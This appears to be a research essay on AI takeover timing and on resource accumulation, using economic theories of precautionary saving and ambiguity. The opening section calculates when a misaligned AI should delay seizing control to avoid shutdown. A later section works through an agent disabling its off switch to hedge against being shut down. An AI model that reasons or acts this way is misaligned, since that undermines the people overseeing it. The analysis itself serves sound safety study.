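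This result depends on the assumption that nothing changes. Suppose that the cost is 40 today and has an even chance of falling to 10 at the next step. Taking control now is worth $99 - 40 = 59$. Waiting one step is worth $1 + 0.99 \times 0.99 \times (99 - 25) \approx 73.5$, so the AI should wait, even though taking control now would be a net gain and waiting risks shutdown. Any AI whose abilities are improving quickly has the same reason to wait, because its cost of taking control is likely to fall.

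Saklakov also argues that if the AI would lose nothing by taking control, and both sides know this, people have reason to shut it down first and no stable peace is possible. People would then be the kind of rivals that shorten the delay. But this argument assumes that people know the AI's goals, and an AI that gathers resources quietly is relying on them not knowing.

*Can the AI afford to wait*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that while an AI waits, further training might change its goal, its developers might replace or abandon it, or some wider misfortune might end the project. The post suggests that the AI would weigh this rate of "goal decay" against the rate at which its chances were improving. Suppose that the AI counts everything short of success as worthless and has a one-in-five chance each year of losing its goal. If its chance of success is 40 per cent now and will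 be 60 per cent next year if it keeps its goal, waiting gives it $0.8 \times 60 = 48$ per cent, so it waits. If the chance would rise to 70 per cent the year after, waiting again would give it $0.8 \times 70 = 56$ per cent, so it acts at 60. The AI in this example knows exactly how its chances will change, so its delay is not due to limited foresight.

Being replaced would matter less to an AI if its successor shared its goals. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* gives reasons to doubt that an early misaligned AI could count on this. If training picks goals more or less at random, two misaligned systems are unlikely to get the same ones. The AI could try to pass its goals on, but its developers have already failed to give an AI the goals they intended, with far more freedom to work on the problem. A hostile plan spanning several generations of models would therefore be hard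 to sustain. It would also be hard to hide, because if the tendency to pursue hidden goals grew gradually from one model to the next, people would probably see lesser attempts first.

Writers who agree that early AI systems have strong reason not to wait still disagree about whether those systems would attempt a takeover. *A “weak” AGI may attempt an unlikely-to-succeed takeover* argues that an AI which expects future systems to satisfy none of its values has less reason to do nothing, and might try even with poor odds. Redwood Research instead imagines an early AI that never finds an opportunity worth the risk of getting caught, so its developers replace it before it tries. The two cases differ in what the AI gives up by trying. An AI that gets nothing it values from its present situation would try with any chance of success, while one that values even a modest part of that situation would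 try only if the chance were high enough. Redwood Research therefore proposes offering such systems something in return for cooperation.

Commenters on the forum post questioned whether an agent's only options are to seize control or bide its time. One pointed out that people who want something rarely think about taking over the world, and that an agent weaker than everyone else combined would probably first consider other ways of getting what it wants, such as being open about its goals and bargaining. If those ways are available, carrying on without seizing control is worth more, so the threshold for seizing it is higher.

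Another commenter doubted that the first systems able to attempt a takeover would time it rationally, and expected some to act too early and others to wait too long. A third replied that any system with more than about a 5 per cent chance of success would probably be quite rational. The second commenter answered that a system could understand the world well and still reason badly about its own values and future selves, since its training may never have selected for that skill. The laboratory results fit this view, because students who understood the task still ended up with very different thresholds. In a large population of such systems, the first attempt would come from one that set its threshold too low, so the average threshold would be a poor guide to when that attempt happened.

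## Why do precautionary savers stop at a finite reserve, and would an AI agent stop?

An agent waiting for the right moment to do something irreversible can also build up a reserve. The theory of precautionary saving describes how large that reserve should be when the future is uncertain. In the best-known models the reserve is finite, but that result depends on how patient the agent is and what it wants, and an AI agent could differ from a household in both.

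### Saving because of risk alone

In 1968, the economist Hayne Leland showed that people who dislike risk do not necessarily save more when their future income becomes riskier. Suppose someone earns 100 now and will earn either 150 or 50 later, with equal chance. Savings earn no interest, and she values consumption equally now and later. If she were sure of earning 100 later, she would save nothing, so anything she saves is due to the risk.

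Let her utility from consuming $c$ be the logarithm of $c$, which makes one extra unit worth $1/c$. She should save the amount $s$ at which an extra unit is worth as much now as it will be later on average:

$$\frac{1}{100-s} = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{150+s} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{50+s}.$$

Her best choice is to save about 11.2 units. If she saved nothing, an extra unit would be worth more later (0.013 on average) than now (0.01), because it would be so valuable in the bad case.

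Now let her utility be quadratic, $c - c^2/400$. An extra unit is then worth $1 - c/200$, which falls in a straight line as consumption rises. It is worth 0.25 if she earns 150 and 0.75 if she earns 50. The average is 0.5, the same as its value at 100, so she saves nothing, even though she dislikes the risk enough to accept a certain 88 later in place of the gamble. With linear utility, an extra unit is always worth the same, so the risk again gives her no reason to save.

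Of the three savers, only the logarithmic one has prudence. The third derivative of her utility function is positive, so the value of an extra unit of consumption rises faster and faster as consumption falls. Kimball (1989), in *Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large*, describes prudence as "the propensity to prepare and forearm oneself in the face of uncertainty", whereas risk aversion is how much one dislikes uncertainty. He measures prudence by $\eta = -u'''/u''$ and shows that a small risk with variance $\sigma^2$ affects saving in the same way as a certain loss of about $\eta\sigma^2/2$.

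For logarithmic utility, prudence $\eta$ is $2/c$. The saver's later consumption averages 111.2 with a variance of 2,500, so the risk has the same effect on her saving as a certain loss of 22.5 in later income. She offsets half of that loss by saving 11.2. If she earned 1,000 now and either 1,050 or 950 later, the same gamble would make her save only 1.25. Her prudence falls as she gets richer, which is one reason her reserve can be finite.

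Comparing a risky income with a safe one differs slightly from comparing a poor forecaster with a good one. Someone who knew in advance what she would earn would save 25 before a bad year and borrow 25 before a good one. Her average saving would be zero, compared with 11.2 for someone who cannot predict her income. But if nobody can borrow, the perfect forecaster saves 25 half of the time and nothing the other half. She then saves 12.5 on average, slightly more than the person who cannot predict.

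### The buffer-stock target

Most households have uncertain incomes, so they must decide how much to hold in reserve from one year to the next. Carroll (1992) defined the target reserve as the level of resources, relative to income, that a household expects to keep. He argued in *Buffer-Stock Saving and the Life Cycle/Permanent Income Hypothesis* (1997) that people with uncertain incomes save towards such a target if they are impatient enough.

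Carroll and Shanker (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations of Buffer Stock Saving*, work out the exact conditions. They measure everything relative to permanent income, roughly what the household earns in a normal year. If it has resources $m_t$ and consumes $c_t$, then next year it has

$$m_{t+1} = \frac{R}{G\,\psi_{t+1}}\,(m_t - c_t) + \xi_{t+1}.$$

Here $R$ is one plus the interest rate and $G$ is one plus the expected growth of income. The shock $\psi$ changes permanent income for good, and $\xi$ is this year's income relative to permanent income. In the baseline, the household has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of earning nothing.

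A household with almost no savings could end up with nothing to eat, so it never spends everything. An extra unit of savings is very valuable to it, but that value falls steeply as the reserve grows. Impatience makes the household want to spend whether its reserve is large or small. When the reserve is below a target size, precaution is stronger than impatience, so the reserve grows on average. Above the target, impatience is stronger and the reserve shrinks.

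We can solve a simpler case by hand. A worker earns 1 a year, savings earn no interest, and each year there is a 2 per cent chance that she loses her income for good. She has logarithmic utility, and she multiplies next year's utility by $\beta$, which is smaller if she is more impatient. Once she has lost her income, she does best to spend a share $1-\beta$ of her remaining savings every year. At the target reserve $a$, she consumes exactly her income, and an extra unit must be worth the same to her whether she spends or saves it:

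$$1 = \beta\left[0.98 + \frac{0.02}{(1-\beta)\,a}\right].$$

If $\beta$ is 0.96, the target is 8.1 years of income. At that point, losing her income would cut her consumption to about a third, and a 2 per cent chance of such a loss is just enough to balance her impatience. The table shows the target for other values.

| $\beta$ | 2% yearly risk of losing income | 4% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
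| 0.96 | 8.1 | 12.2 |
| 0.99 | 66 | 80 |

These reserves are large because the worker never earns again. In Carroll and Shanker's baseline, where a normal year usually follows a year of no income, the target is less than two years' income, including the current year's. Doubling the risk in the table raises the target by 20 to 75 per cent, but raising $\beta$ from 0.90 to 0.99 multiplies it by at least 30. As $\beta$ approaches 1, the target grows without limit.

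### When a target exists

Carroll and Shanker use the utility function $c^{1-\rho}/(1-\rho)$, where a higher $\rho$ means a stronger taste for even consumption. Without any risk, the household would want its consumption to grow by a factor of $(R\beta)^{1/\rho}$ each year. It is impatient in the relevant sense if that is slower than its income grows:

$$\frac{(R\beta)^{1/\rho}}{G} < 1.$$

Carroll and Shanker call this growth impatience. With $\rho = 2$, a household with $\beta = 0.96$, $R = 1.03$ and $G = 1.03$ has a figure of 0.965, so it meets the condition. A household with $\beta = 0.99$, $R = 1.04$ and $G = 1.00$ has a figure of 1.015, so it fails the condition and has no target. If that second household expected its income to grow by 3 per cent a year, its figure would be 0.985 and it would have a target, because someone who expects to be much richer soon has less reason to save, however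 patient she is.

Income risk makes the condition stricter because the left side has to be multiplied by the average of $1/\psi$, which is about 1.01 if permanent income typically varies by 10 per cent from year to year. This correction raises the first household's figure to 0.975, so it still has a target. In Carroll and Shanker's baseline, it raises the figure from 0.970 to 0.980.

If Carroll and Shanker make the variance of these permanent shocks four times as large, the corrected condition fails. They explain that uncertainty by itself does not lead to unlimited hoarding here, because the target is a ratio of savings to income, which doubles when income halves even if the household saves nothing more. Households whose ratio rises in this way have become poorer and make up less of the economy, and they show that total savings can still grow at the same rate as total income.

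A reserve kept at a stable ratio to income still grows as income grows. A household that always holds one year's income in reserve will hold ten times as much if its income grows tenfold. If an AI agent had a buffer-stock target, its reserve would likewise depend on the scale of its activities, so an agent that ran a large business would hold a large reserve.

### Being unable to borrow

A household may also save because it cannot borrow. *Household Saving in LDCs*, a paper on saving in poorer countries, points out that people may be unable to borrow when they most need to, so they have a reason to save in good times.

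A borrowing limit can make even a person without prudence save. Suppose someone with the quadratic utility above earns 100 this year, 150 or 50 (equally likely) next year, and 100 the year after. If she can borrow, she saves nothing, because she could spread a loss next year over the last two years. If she can't borrow and saves nothing, she will have only 50 to spend in a bad year, even though she will earn 100 the year after. She should therefore save about 7 this year.

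In *Saving and Liquidity Constraints*, Deaton (1989) studies impatient people who cannot borrow and whose income varies independently from year to year, like that of a poor farmer. They spend everything when their income and savings together are below a critical level, and save some when the total is above it. He finds that they can keep their consumption much smoother than their income without holding very much in savings. When bad years tend to follow each other, reserves smooth consumption less well and cost more.

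If every change in income is permanent, Deaton's impatient households typically do best to spend all their income and hold no reserve. Unlike the worker in the example above, they do not risk losing their entire income, and a small reserve cannot do much about a moderate loss that lasts forever. This limits the claim that poor prediction leads to larger reserves. An agent has good reason to hold a reserve against temporary setbacks it can't predict, but may have much less reason to hold one against lasting changes it can't predict.

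For an AI agent, borrowing could mean asking its user for more money or renting more computing capacity when it runs short. An agent that could rely on getting these would have less reason to build up reserves, much as an insured household needs to save less.

### Savers who never stop

*Optimal Intertemporal Consumption under Uncertainty* (Chamberlain and Wilson, 2000) models a saver who lives forever and whose income and interest rate may both be random. If the long-run interest rate is higher than the rate at which she discounts the future, her consumption and wealth eventually grow past any level. This happens even if her income is certain, so the growth isn't caused by her limited ability to predict.

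If the two rates are equal, her consumption settles at a finite level when her income is certain but grows without limit when her income is sufficiently random. This is because she saves so that she does not expect extra wealth to become more valuable over time, and Chamberlain and Wilson prove that its value must then settle down. It cannot settle at a positive level while unexpected changes in income keep making her richer or poorer, so it must settle at zero, which requires unlimited wealth.

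This is the strongest support that the theory of saving gives to the claim about bounded agents, since limited prediction turns a finite reserve into an unlimited one. But it requires the two rates to be exactly equal. A slightly more impatient saver normally has a finite target again, although it may be very large.

Deaton notes, however, that impatience does not guarantee a finite reserve under exponential utility, such as $-e^{-c}$. A person with this utility function is equally prudent however rich she is, so a risk of losing 50 adds as much to her saving when she has a million as when she has 100. Her precaution can therefore outweigh her impatience at every level of wealth. A finite target depends on precaution fading as the reserve grows, and on the saver being impatient enough to stop when it has faded.

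Growth without limit can also be slow. The household in the second case above, with a figure of 1.015, would eventually increase its consumption by about 1.5 per cent a year, doubling it every 48 years. If it could earn 50 per cent a year on its savings, its consumption would double about every three and a half years. For anyone worried about an agent's growing power, the speed of growth probably matters more than whether it has a limit.

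### What would stop an AI agent?

In these models, whether a saver stops accumulating depends on how patient she is, what she wants and what her resources earn. The quality of her forecasts matters only in the special case where her discount rate equals the interest rate, when bad forecasts make her accumulate without limit. Patience, wants and returns all have counterparts in an AI agent.

An agent with a short task can use only a limited reserve. Suppose it must complete 100 steps, each with a 10 per cent chance of failing once, and each failure takes one unit of computing time to repair. A reserve of 18 units is enough more than 99 per cent of the time. If the agent thinks the chance of failure is equally likely to be 5 or 15 per cent, it needs 23 units to be as safe. Uncertainty about the failure rate increases the reserve it needs, but the agent could never use more than 100 units and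 has no reason to keep them after the task is finished.

An agent without a fixed end is more like the savers in Chamberlain and Wilson's theorem. Deaton considers patient savers with infinite horizons not very relevant to individual people, "dynasties and central planners apart". An AI agent might be another exception because it does not age. But its developers may replace it, which could have the same effect as impatience. Suppose the patient household with $\beta = 0.99$ were an agent that had a 20 per cent chance of being replaced each year and cared about nothing that happened afterwards. Its effective $\beta$ would fall to 0.79 and its figure from 1.015 to 0.91, so it would have a target.

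An agent whose goal concerns the outside world may still care what happens after it is replaced. The machine whose goal is to keep a button pressed, for example, would want the button to stay pressed after the machine was gone. The risk of replacement might lead it to build its fortress sooner, which would use up its resources but leave something hard to undo.

Whether an agent stops at a finite reserve also depends on its goal. An agent that values every paperclip equally has a linear goal and no prudence, so uncertainty gives it no reason to hold a reserve. It either invests all its steel or turns it all into paperclips. Suppose that invested steel grows by 4 per cent a year and that the agent values next year's paperclips at 0.99 times this year's. Each year of waiting increases the value of its steel by about 3 per cent, so it invests everything until its last year. If it valued next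 year's paperclips at only 0.95 times this year's, waiting would reduce the steel's value by about 1 per cent a year, and it would use all its steel immediately.

An agent should stop accumulating resources once it has fully achieved its goal, but it may continue indefinitely if more resources always bring it slightly closer to a limit it never reaches. Chamberlain and Wilson's saver accumulates forever even though her utility has an upper limit, because consuming more always increases it slightly. Bostrom's agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips has the same problem if it can always become slightly more certain that there are 32.

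Even a very small cost would stop such an agent. Suppose each unit of resources spent on checking halves the chance that the agent is wrong, so that the first unit adds 1/2 to its chance of success, the second 1/4 and the tenth about 1/1,000. If a unit costs the agent as much as a 1/1,000 chance of success, it stops after nine units. If a unit costs a thousandth as much, it stops after 19. It would go on forever only if resources cost nothing or the agent did not care about the cost.

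Losses in storage have a similar effect. Grain rots, computer hardware loses value, and unused rented computing time can't be stored. If the patient household's savings lost 5 per cent of their value each year instead of earning 4 per cent, its figure would fall from 1.015 to 0.97 and it would have a target. Money is easier to store, so an agent that wanted to hold a large reserve for a long time would probably choose it over hardware.

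A high enough return on savings removes the target. With $\beta = 0.96$, income growth of 3 per cent and $\rho = 2$, this happens once savings earn more than about 10.5 per cent a year, or about 8.3 per cent after the correction for income risk. Few households can earn that much safely year after year. An AI agent that could use computing capacity to earn money and buy more capacity might earn such returns for a while, and during that time it would keep accumulating even if it were as impatient as an ordinary household. If its returns fell as it grew, a target could appear later.

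All of these agents also correctly calculate when to stop, but an agent with limited planning may not. It might instead follow a rule such as "keep the barn full", which has a stopping point, or "take more whenever you can", which has none. We cannot predict from the theory of precautionary saving which rule it would learn.

### Telling precaution from the pursuit of returns

An agent can gather resources to guard against a shortage or because resources produce more resources. If the risk of a shortage disappears, a precautionary saver spends part of her reserve, while a saver who wants the returns has no reason to. Carroll finds that standard models of saving over a lifetime predict much more saving when interest rates rise, while in the buffer-stock model the rate has almost no effect because the household is only trying to keep its target. The response to interest rates can distinguish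 the two motives only while a target exists, and a high enough return removes the target.

In *Portfolio Choice with Competing Precautionary and Accumulation Goals*, Campbell, Capponi and Parashar (2026) model a household that wants to be able to pay for both an emergency, which may come at any time, and a planned expense such as college, which has a fixed date. The household must pay for each in full or not at all, and it maximises a weighted sum of its chances of paying for each.

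In a simplified version, suppose that the household has 90, college costs 60 and is due now, and the emergency will come next year and cost 40. If the household pays for college, it has 30 left and can cover the emergency only by betting on a risky investment that succeeds half the time. If the emergency has a weight of 0.7 and college 0.3, paying for college gains 0.3 but loses half of 0.7, or 0.35, in expectation. The household therefore refuses to pay for college, although it has enough money. With 100, it can pay for both. However much it has, it never needs to hold more than 40 for the emergency, because it can fully achieve its goal.

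Campbell and colleagues find that a household holding an emergency reserve has less to invest for growth, and that this effect grows as emergencies become more likely. An AI agent that wants both a reserve and growth could therefore accumulate resources more slowly because of its caution. This counts against assuming that precaution simply makes an agent seek more power.

In their model, being able to refuse the planned expense is worth most at intermediate levels of wealth, and so is keeping all the money in one account instead of a separate one for each goal. In one example, a household with separate accounts needs about 6,000 dollars more to do as well as one with 33,000 in a single account. Both advantages disappear for a household that can easily pay for everything, so further wealth adds little flexibility. An agent that kept gathering resources beyond that point would need some other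 reason, such as a goal that always benefits from more.

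## Does distrust of one's own model lead to hoarding or to hedging?

The savers in the previous section did not know what they would earn, but they knew the odds. An agent with limited ability to predict may not know even the odds, a situation economists call ambiguity. If it distrusts its own model, it could gather more resources to be safe, or it could rearrange what it already has so that no single mistake would hurt it much.

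### Ellsberg's urn and the worst-case rule

In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns. One holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. A person names a colour, draws a ball from either urn and wins 10 if it matches. Ellsberg argued that most people would rather draw from the first urn, where they know the chance of winning, whichever colour they have to name.

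No single estimate of the odds can justify preferring the first urn for both bets. Someone who prefers it when betting on red must think that red has less than an even chance in the second urn. If she also prefers it when betting on black, she must think the same of black, but the two chances have to add up to one. According to Barlevy's *Policymaking under uncertainty* (2009), experiments with real choices, beginning with Becker and Brownson's in 1964, confirmed that people behave as Ellsberg expected.

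Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) explain such behaviour with a worst-case rule. The person considers a whole set $C$ of possible probabilities and values an act $f$ at

$$J(f) = \min_{P \in C} E_P[u(f)],$$

which is its expected utility under the least favourable probabilities in the set. If the person thinks that the second urn contains between 30 and 70 red balls, a bet on either colour is worth 3 to her, and the same bet on the first urn is worth 5.

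They derive the rule from conditions on a person's preferences. The most important one here is a taste for hedging, meaning that if she likes two acts equally, she likes a mixture of them at least as much. Barlevy points out that the theorem shows the rule is coherent, but not that many people follow it or that anyone without known probabilities should.

### Splitting the tools

Suppose an agent must prepare for a task, and the chance that it will be task A is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7. One tool yields 10 if A arises and nothing otherwise, and another yields 10 only if A does not arise. Either tool alone has a worst-case expected value of 3, because the chance of A could be as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.7. Half of each yields 5 whether or not A arises. The agent can therefore raise its worst case from 3 to 5 by splitting its holdings between the tools, without increasing the total.

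Splitting the tools helps only an agent that doubts the odds. For an agent sure of an even chance, every division yields 5 on average.

A general tool can also protect the agent. If it yielded 6 on any task, the agent would prefer it to the split, but would hold it instead of the other two tools. If it yielded only 4, the split would be better and just as safe.

The split works because the two tools fail in opposite situations. Real assets rarely offset each other this well. Izhakian (2012) argues that full diversification is not necessarily best for investors who are averse to ambiguity. Xepapadeas and Vardas (2004), in *Uncertainty Aversion, Robust Control and Asset Holdings*, find that an investor who fears her model is wrong could put a larger share of her wealth into risky assets than the standard theory recommends. With two risky assets, she holds more of one and less of the other.

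### Doing less when the effects are unclear

Ambiguity can also lead an agent to do nothing. Suppose an agent with no tools can trade a contract that pays 10 if task A arises. It puts the chance of A between 0.3 and 0.7 and judges each trade by its worst case. If it buys, the worst case is a chance of 0.3, so it will pay at most 3. If it sells short, it owes 10 when A arises, so the worst case is a chance of 0.7 and it will accept no less than 7. At any price between 3 and 7 it does not trade. An agent sure of an even chance would buy below 5 and sell above it.

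In *Uncertainty Aversion, Risk Aversion, and the Optimal Choice of Portfolio*, Dow and Werlang (1992) showed that an uncertainty-averse agent will neither buy an asset nor sell it short over a range of prices, a result economists call portfolio inertia. In their 1988 working paper, they note that ordinary expected utility predicts a single such price, and show that the range widens as the agent becomes more averse to uncertainty. Because of this inertia, an agent deciding whether to acquire an unfamiliar resource holds less of it.

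William Brainard found a related effect in 1967, without any ambiguity. A central bank wants to bring inflation back to its target. Inflation is $x$ points too high, and each point on the interest rate lowers it by $k$ points on average. If the bank is unsure of this effect, with a variance of $\sigma_k^2$, and wants to keep the average squared miss small, it should raise the rate by

$$r = \frac{x}{k + \sigma_k^2/k}.$$

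With $x = 3$ and $k = 1$, a bank that knows the effect exactly raises the rate by 3 points. If the variance of the effect is 0.25, it raises the rate by 2.4 points, and if the variance is 1, by only 1.5. A larger move multiplies the unknown effect, which makes inflation harder to predict. Uncertainty about other influences on inflation does not change how much the bank raises the rate, because it faces that uncertainty whatever it does.

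Barlevy works out how much the bank raises the rate if it knows only a range for the effect and uses the worst-case rule. If each point of increase lowers inflation by between 0.5 and 1.5, the bank raises the rate by 3 points, just as it would if it were certain. If the range runs from 0.5 to 2.5, it raises the rate by 2 points. If the effect might have the wrong sign, it leaves the rate unchanged.

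This last change is abrupt. With a range from 0.1 to 1.9, the bank still raises the rate by 3, even though this only reduces its worst possible miss from 3 points to 2.7. With a slightly wider range, it doesn't raise the rate at all. Barlevy finds the rule less appealing in such cases because it changes policy drastically for a tiny gain in one scenario.

Distrusting one's own model does not always lead to caution. In Barlevy's example, based on work by Thomas Sargent, a policymaker doesn't know how long disturbances last. Suppose that between 50 and 90 per cent of each disturbance carries over to the next period. If the policymaker offset 70 per cent, the midpoint, and disturbances turned out to be long-lasting, its errors would grow large and persist. Under the worst-case rule, it would offset about 77 per cent. Onatski and Stock (2000) report in *Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty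 in a Small Model of the U.S. Economy* that policies designed to withstand a wrong model are more aggressive in most cases, but not all.

### A saver who fears a wrong model

Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini (1999), in *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing*, apply the same approach, robust control, to saving. Their household uses a forecast of its income as its reference model but fears that the forecast is wrong. It has quadratic utility and therefore no prudence, so risk alone would not make it save.

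The household plans as if it had an opponent that wanted to hurt it. The household chooses its consumption $c$, and the opponent shifts the average of the coming income shock by $v$ standard deviations. An opponent free to choose any shift could ruin every plan, so the model makes it pay a penalty for departing from the reference model:

$$\max_c \min_v \left\{ u(c) + \beta\left(\theta v^2 + E_v[V]\right)\right\}.$$

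Here $\beta$ is the weight on the next period and $E_v[V]$ is the expected value of the household's future after the shift. If $\theta$ is large, the opponent faces a large penalty for even a small departure, so the household trusts its forecast almost completely. The household guards against a wide range of other models when $\theta$ is small.

A two-year example with equal weight on each year shows how this leads to saving. The quadratic saver from the previous section, whose utility is $c - c^2/400$, earns 100 now and expects to earn 100 next year, with a standard deviation of 50. If she trusts this forecast, she saves nothing. If $\theta$ is 50, the opponent lowers next year's average income by 13.3, and she saves 6.7 to keep her consumption even. If the standard deviation is 100 and $\theta$ is still 50, the opponent can lower her average income further for the same penalty. The reduction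 is then 66.7, and she saves 33.3. Risk now raises her saving although her utility has no prudence. With the smaller standard deviation, the calculation breaks down if $\theta$ is 6.25 or less, because the penalty would then no longer limit the harm the opponent could do.

Over a long life, a household that distrusts its forecast behaves like a more patient one that trusts it. QuantEcon's online lecture *Robust Consumption Smoothing and Precautionary Savings* gives a formula for this when the household's impatience offsets the interest rate. In its example economy, a distrustful household with a $\beta$ of 0.95 and a $\theta$ of about 15 saves as much as a trusting one with a $\beta$ of about 0.97. The distrustful household's consumption tends to rise over time instead of staying level.

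This is the strongest case that distrust leads to hoarding, because patience mattered more than risk in determining whether a saver stopped at a finite reserve. But the model itself does not predict unlimited hoarding, because with quadratic utility, consumption beyond a certain level is of no use.

The opponent does the most harm by making bad news last longer, because savings help little against a lasting fall in income. In QuantEcon's example, permanent shocks account for 99 per cent of the variation that matters to the household.

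A household that trusts its model and a less patient one that distrusts its model can also save exactly the same amount. QuantEcon's *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing*, a lecture on the 1999 paper, explains that data on consumption and saving therefore cannot reveal how much a household distrusts its model, although asset prices can. Similarly, an observer who saw only the size of an AI agent's reserve could not tell how much the agent distrusted its model.

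How much an agent should distrust its model depends on the evidence. Hansen and his co-authors suggest asking how often a statistician would pick the wrong model if she had to choose between the reference model and the feared one. They regard the fear as plausible if she would be wrong at least a fifth of the time. For one feared model in QuantEcon's example, she would be wrong 33 per cent of the time with 40 quarters of data, but only 2 per cent with 160. An agent with little information therefore has good reason to distrust its model and save more, but the reason weakens as it learns. This supports the claim that bounded agents seek more resources when the limit is on their ability to predict, provided they realise their models may be wrong.

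### Unknown income and unknown returns

Economists have since asked whether ambiguity raises saving for other kinds of people. The saver in the previous section had logarithmic utility and earned 100 now and either 150 or 50 later. She saved 11.2 when the two later incomes were equally likely. If she knows only that the chance of the bad year is between 0.3 and 0.7, she plans for 0.7 under the worst-case rule and saves 17.6.

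Several papers reach similar conclusions using a milder rule, which gives extra weight to unfavourable probabilities without considering only the worst. With this rule, Peter (2019), in *Revisiting precautionary saving under ambiguity*, finds that both ambiguity and a stronger aversion to it raise saving. Berger (2014), in *Precautionary saving and the notion of ambiguity prudence*, links the extra saving to ambiguity prudence, a counterpart of ordinary prudence for unknown probabilities. Baillon (2017), in *Prudence with Respect to Ambiguity*, finds that preferences with a penalty like the one above imply ambiguity prudence. However, Kajii and Xue (2016), in *Precautionary saving with changing income ambiguity*, need an extra condition on the income risks to show that saving rises with ambiguity, and they argue that this condition is indispensable.

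All of these results concern ambiguity about income. An agent that doubts what its savings will be worth may save less. Suppose a person has 100 to divide between two years, and her savings will be multiplied by an unknown factor between 0.5 and 1.5. If she knew they would keep their value, she would save 50. Under the worst-case rule, she plans for 0.5. With utility $\sqrt{c}$ she saves only 33, because she expects to lose half of whatever she saves. With utility $-1/c$, which implies a stronger preference for even consumption, she saves 59, because she needs to put away more to have enough later. An agent that fears its stores will rot or be confiscated faces the same choice.

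Saving also depends on whether the agent can hedge. Suppose the logarithmic saver can sign a contract that takes 50 from her in the good year and gives her 50 in the bad one. She then has 100 next year either way, so she saves nothing, though she distrusts the odds as much as before. She saved 17.6 earlier only because she had no way to move money from the good year to the bad one.

### Pessimistic AI agents

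AI researchers have also proposed agents that plan for the worst case. In 2020, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter described an idealised agent that learns from rewards and keeps a set of models of the world. It chooses the plan that does best under the least favourable model, and its designers can make it more pessimistic by enlarging the set. Cohen and Hutter proved that, under an assumption about the models it starts with, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will very probably never cause a kind of event that has not happened before. Such an agent would explore very little, so it can hand decisions to a mentor, such as a human, which it does less and less often as it learns.

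This pessimism would discourage an agent from seizing control of a power grid if that had never happened before, but would not stop it from renting more computers every month if it had often done so. The result is a proof about an idealised agent, not a test of a real system.

A pessimistic agent might also try to remove whatever threatens it, since that makes a loss less likely. *The Impact of Ambiguity Prudence on Insurance and Prevention* derives conditions under which aversion to ambiguity makes people spend more both on making a loss smaller and on making it less likely.

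Suppose an agent's work is worth 100 to it if it keeps running and nothing if people shut it down. The agent believes the chance of shutdown is between 0.1 and 0.5. It can disable its off switch, which leaves it with 85 instead of 100. If it judges each option by its worst case, it disables the switch, because leaving the switch alone is worth only 50 when the chance of shutdown is 0.5. An agent sure that the chance was 0.1 would leave the switch alone, since that would be worth 90. Disabling the switch is a hedge in the same sense as splitting the tools, because the result no longer depends on the unknown chance.

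Now suppose the attempt's chance of success is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.9, and people will certainly shut the agent down if it fails. In the worst case, trying is worth 0.2 × 85 = 17, so the agent leaves the switch alone. It would try only if the lowest possible chance of success were at least 59 per cent.

The worst-case rule therefore restrains an agent when it understands its present situation better than the consequences of interfering. Brainard's central bank was cautious because it faced the unknown effect only if it acted. An agent that fears an unpredictable shutdown faces ambiguity even if it does nothing, so pessimism alone does not make it safe. People could weaken its reason to interfere by making their own behaviour more predictable. If the agent knew that the chance of shutdown was at most 0.1, it would not give up 15 to remove the switch, even if the removal were certain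 to succeed.

### When distrust enlarges holdings

In the example of the two tools, the agent could hold half of each. Some resources, such as bridges, are useless in halves. Suppose the agent can buy only whole tools and pays for each one. The table compares an agent that is sure A's chance is 0.7 with one that knows only that it is between 0.3 and 0.7 and uses the worst-case rule.

| Cost of each tool | Sure of 0.7 | Knows only the range |
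|---|---|---|
| 2 | buys both | buys both |
| 4 | buys the tool for A | buys both |
| 6 | buys the tool for A | buys neither |

When each tool costs 4, the distrustful agent buys two instead of one, because two guarantee a gain of 2 while one could lead to a loss of 1. When each tool costs 6, buying two guarantees a loss of 2, so the agent buys none. Distrust therefore leads the agent to buy more only when the price of buying both tools is low enough.

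Money and computing capacity are easy to divide and useful for many tasks, so an agent that is unsure which task will arise doesn't need to spread them across tasks or hold more of them. It may need more if it is unsure how much a task will take. For example, if it must finish a job that will use between 10 and 30 units of computing time, it should hold 30, while an agent that knows the job will take 20 needs only 20.

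Neither agent has any use for a 31st unit, but the limit of 30 comes from the range of possibilities that the distrustful agent considers. Barlevy notes that in most economic applications this range is an artificial construct, and that changing it often changes the recommended policy. An agent that kept adding slightly worse cases to its range would never hold enough. The worst-case rule does not determine where the agent should stop, because the rule takes the range as given.

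## Do people who plan badly save more or less?

The savers in the last two sections worked out how best to respond to uncertainty, even when they did not know the odds. Most people find that calculation hard, so they do it rarely or leave parts of it out. Economists have modelled these shortcuts in several ways and disagree about whether they raise or lower saving. Saving usually rises in models where people know how poorly they keep track of their own finances.

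### Savers who seldom make a plan

Reis (2004), in *Inattentive Consumers*, describes a person who plans perfectly but each time pays a cost to find out about her finances, work out what they mean and decide what to do. She therefore plans only occasionally, and in between follows her last plan without looking at news.

Someone who checks her finances only occasionally can plan either her spending or her saving. Suppose her pay averages 100 a month and typically varies by 20, independently from month to month. If she plans to spend 95 a month, the surprises in her pay accumulate in her bank account. After a year, the balance will typically be about 69 above or below what she expected. The longer she goes without checking, the further the balance can drift, so she spends less to protect herself against a run of bad months. If she instead saves 5 a month and spends the rest, her account grows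 by exactly 60 a year, but every surprise changes her spending, so she lives hand to mouth.

For someone who plans her spending, Reis calculates that the best time between plans is

$$d = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{4K}{\alpha\sigma^2}}\right).$$

$K$ is the cost of making a plan, $r$ is the interest rate, and $\alpha$ is the consumer's aversion to risk. The variance $\sigma^2$ measures how much news changes her wealth, including the income she expects to earn. She plans more often when her income is riskier, because her wealth could change more between plans. When she makes a plan, she sets her spending $r\sqrt{\alpha\sigma^2K}$ lower than someone who could plan for free would. Half of this reduction pays for her future plans, and the other half is extra precautionary saving.

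The table applies these formulas to Reis's main figures for American earnings, with an average income of 6,926 dollars a quarter.

| Cost of each plan (dollars) | Years between plans | Reduction in quarterly spending (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.0 | 7 |
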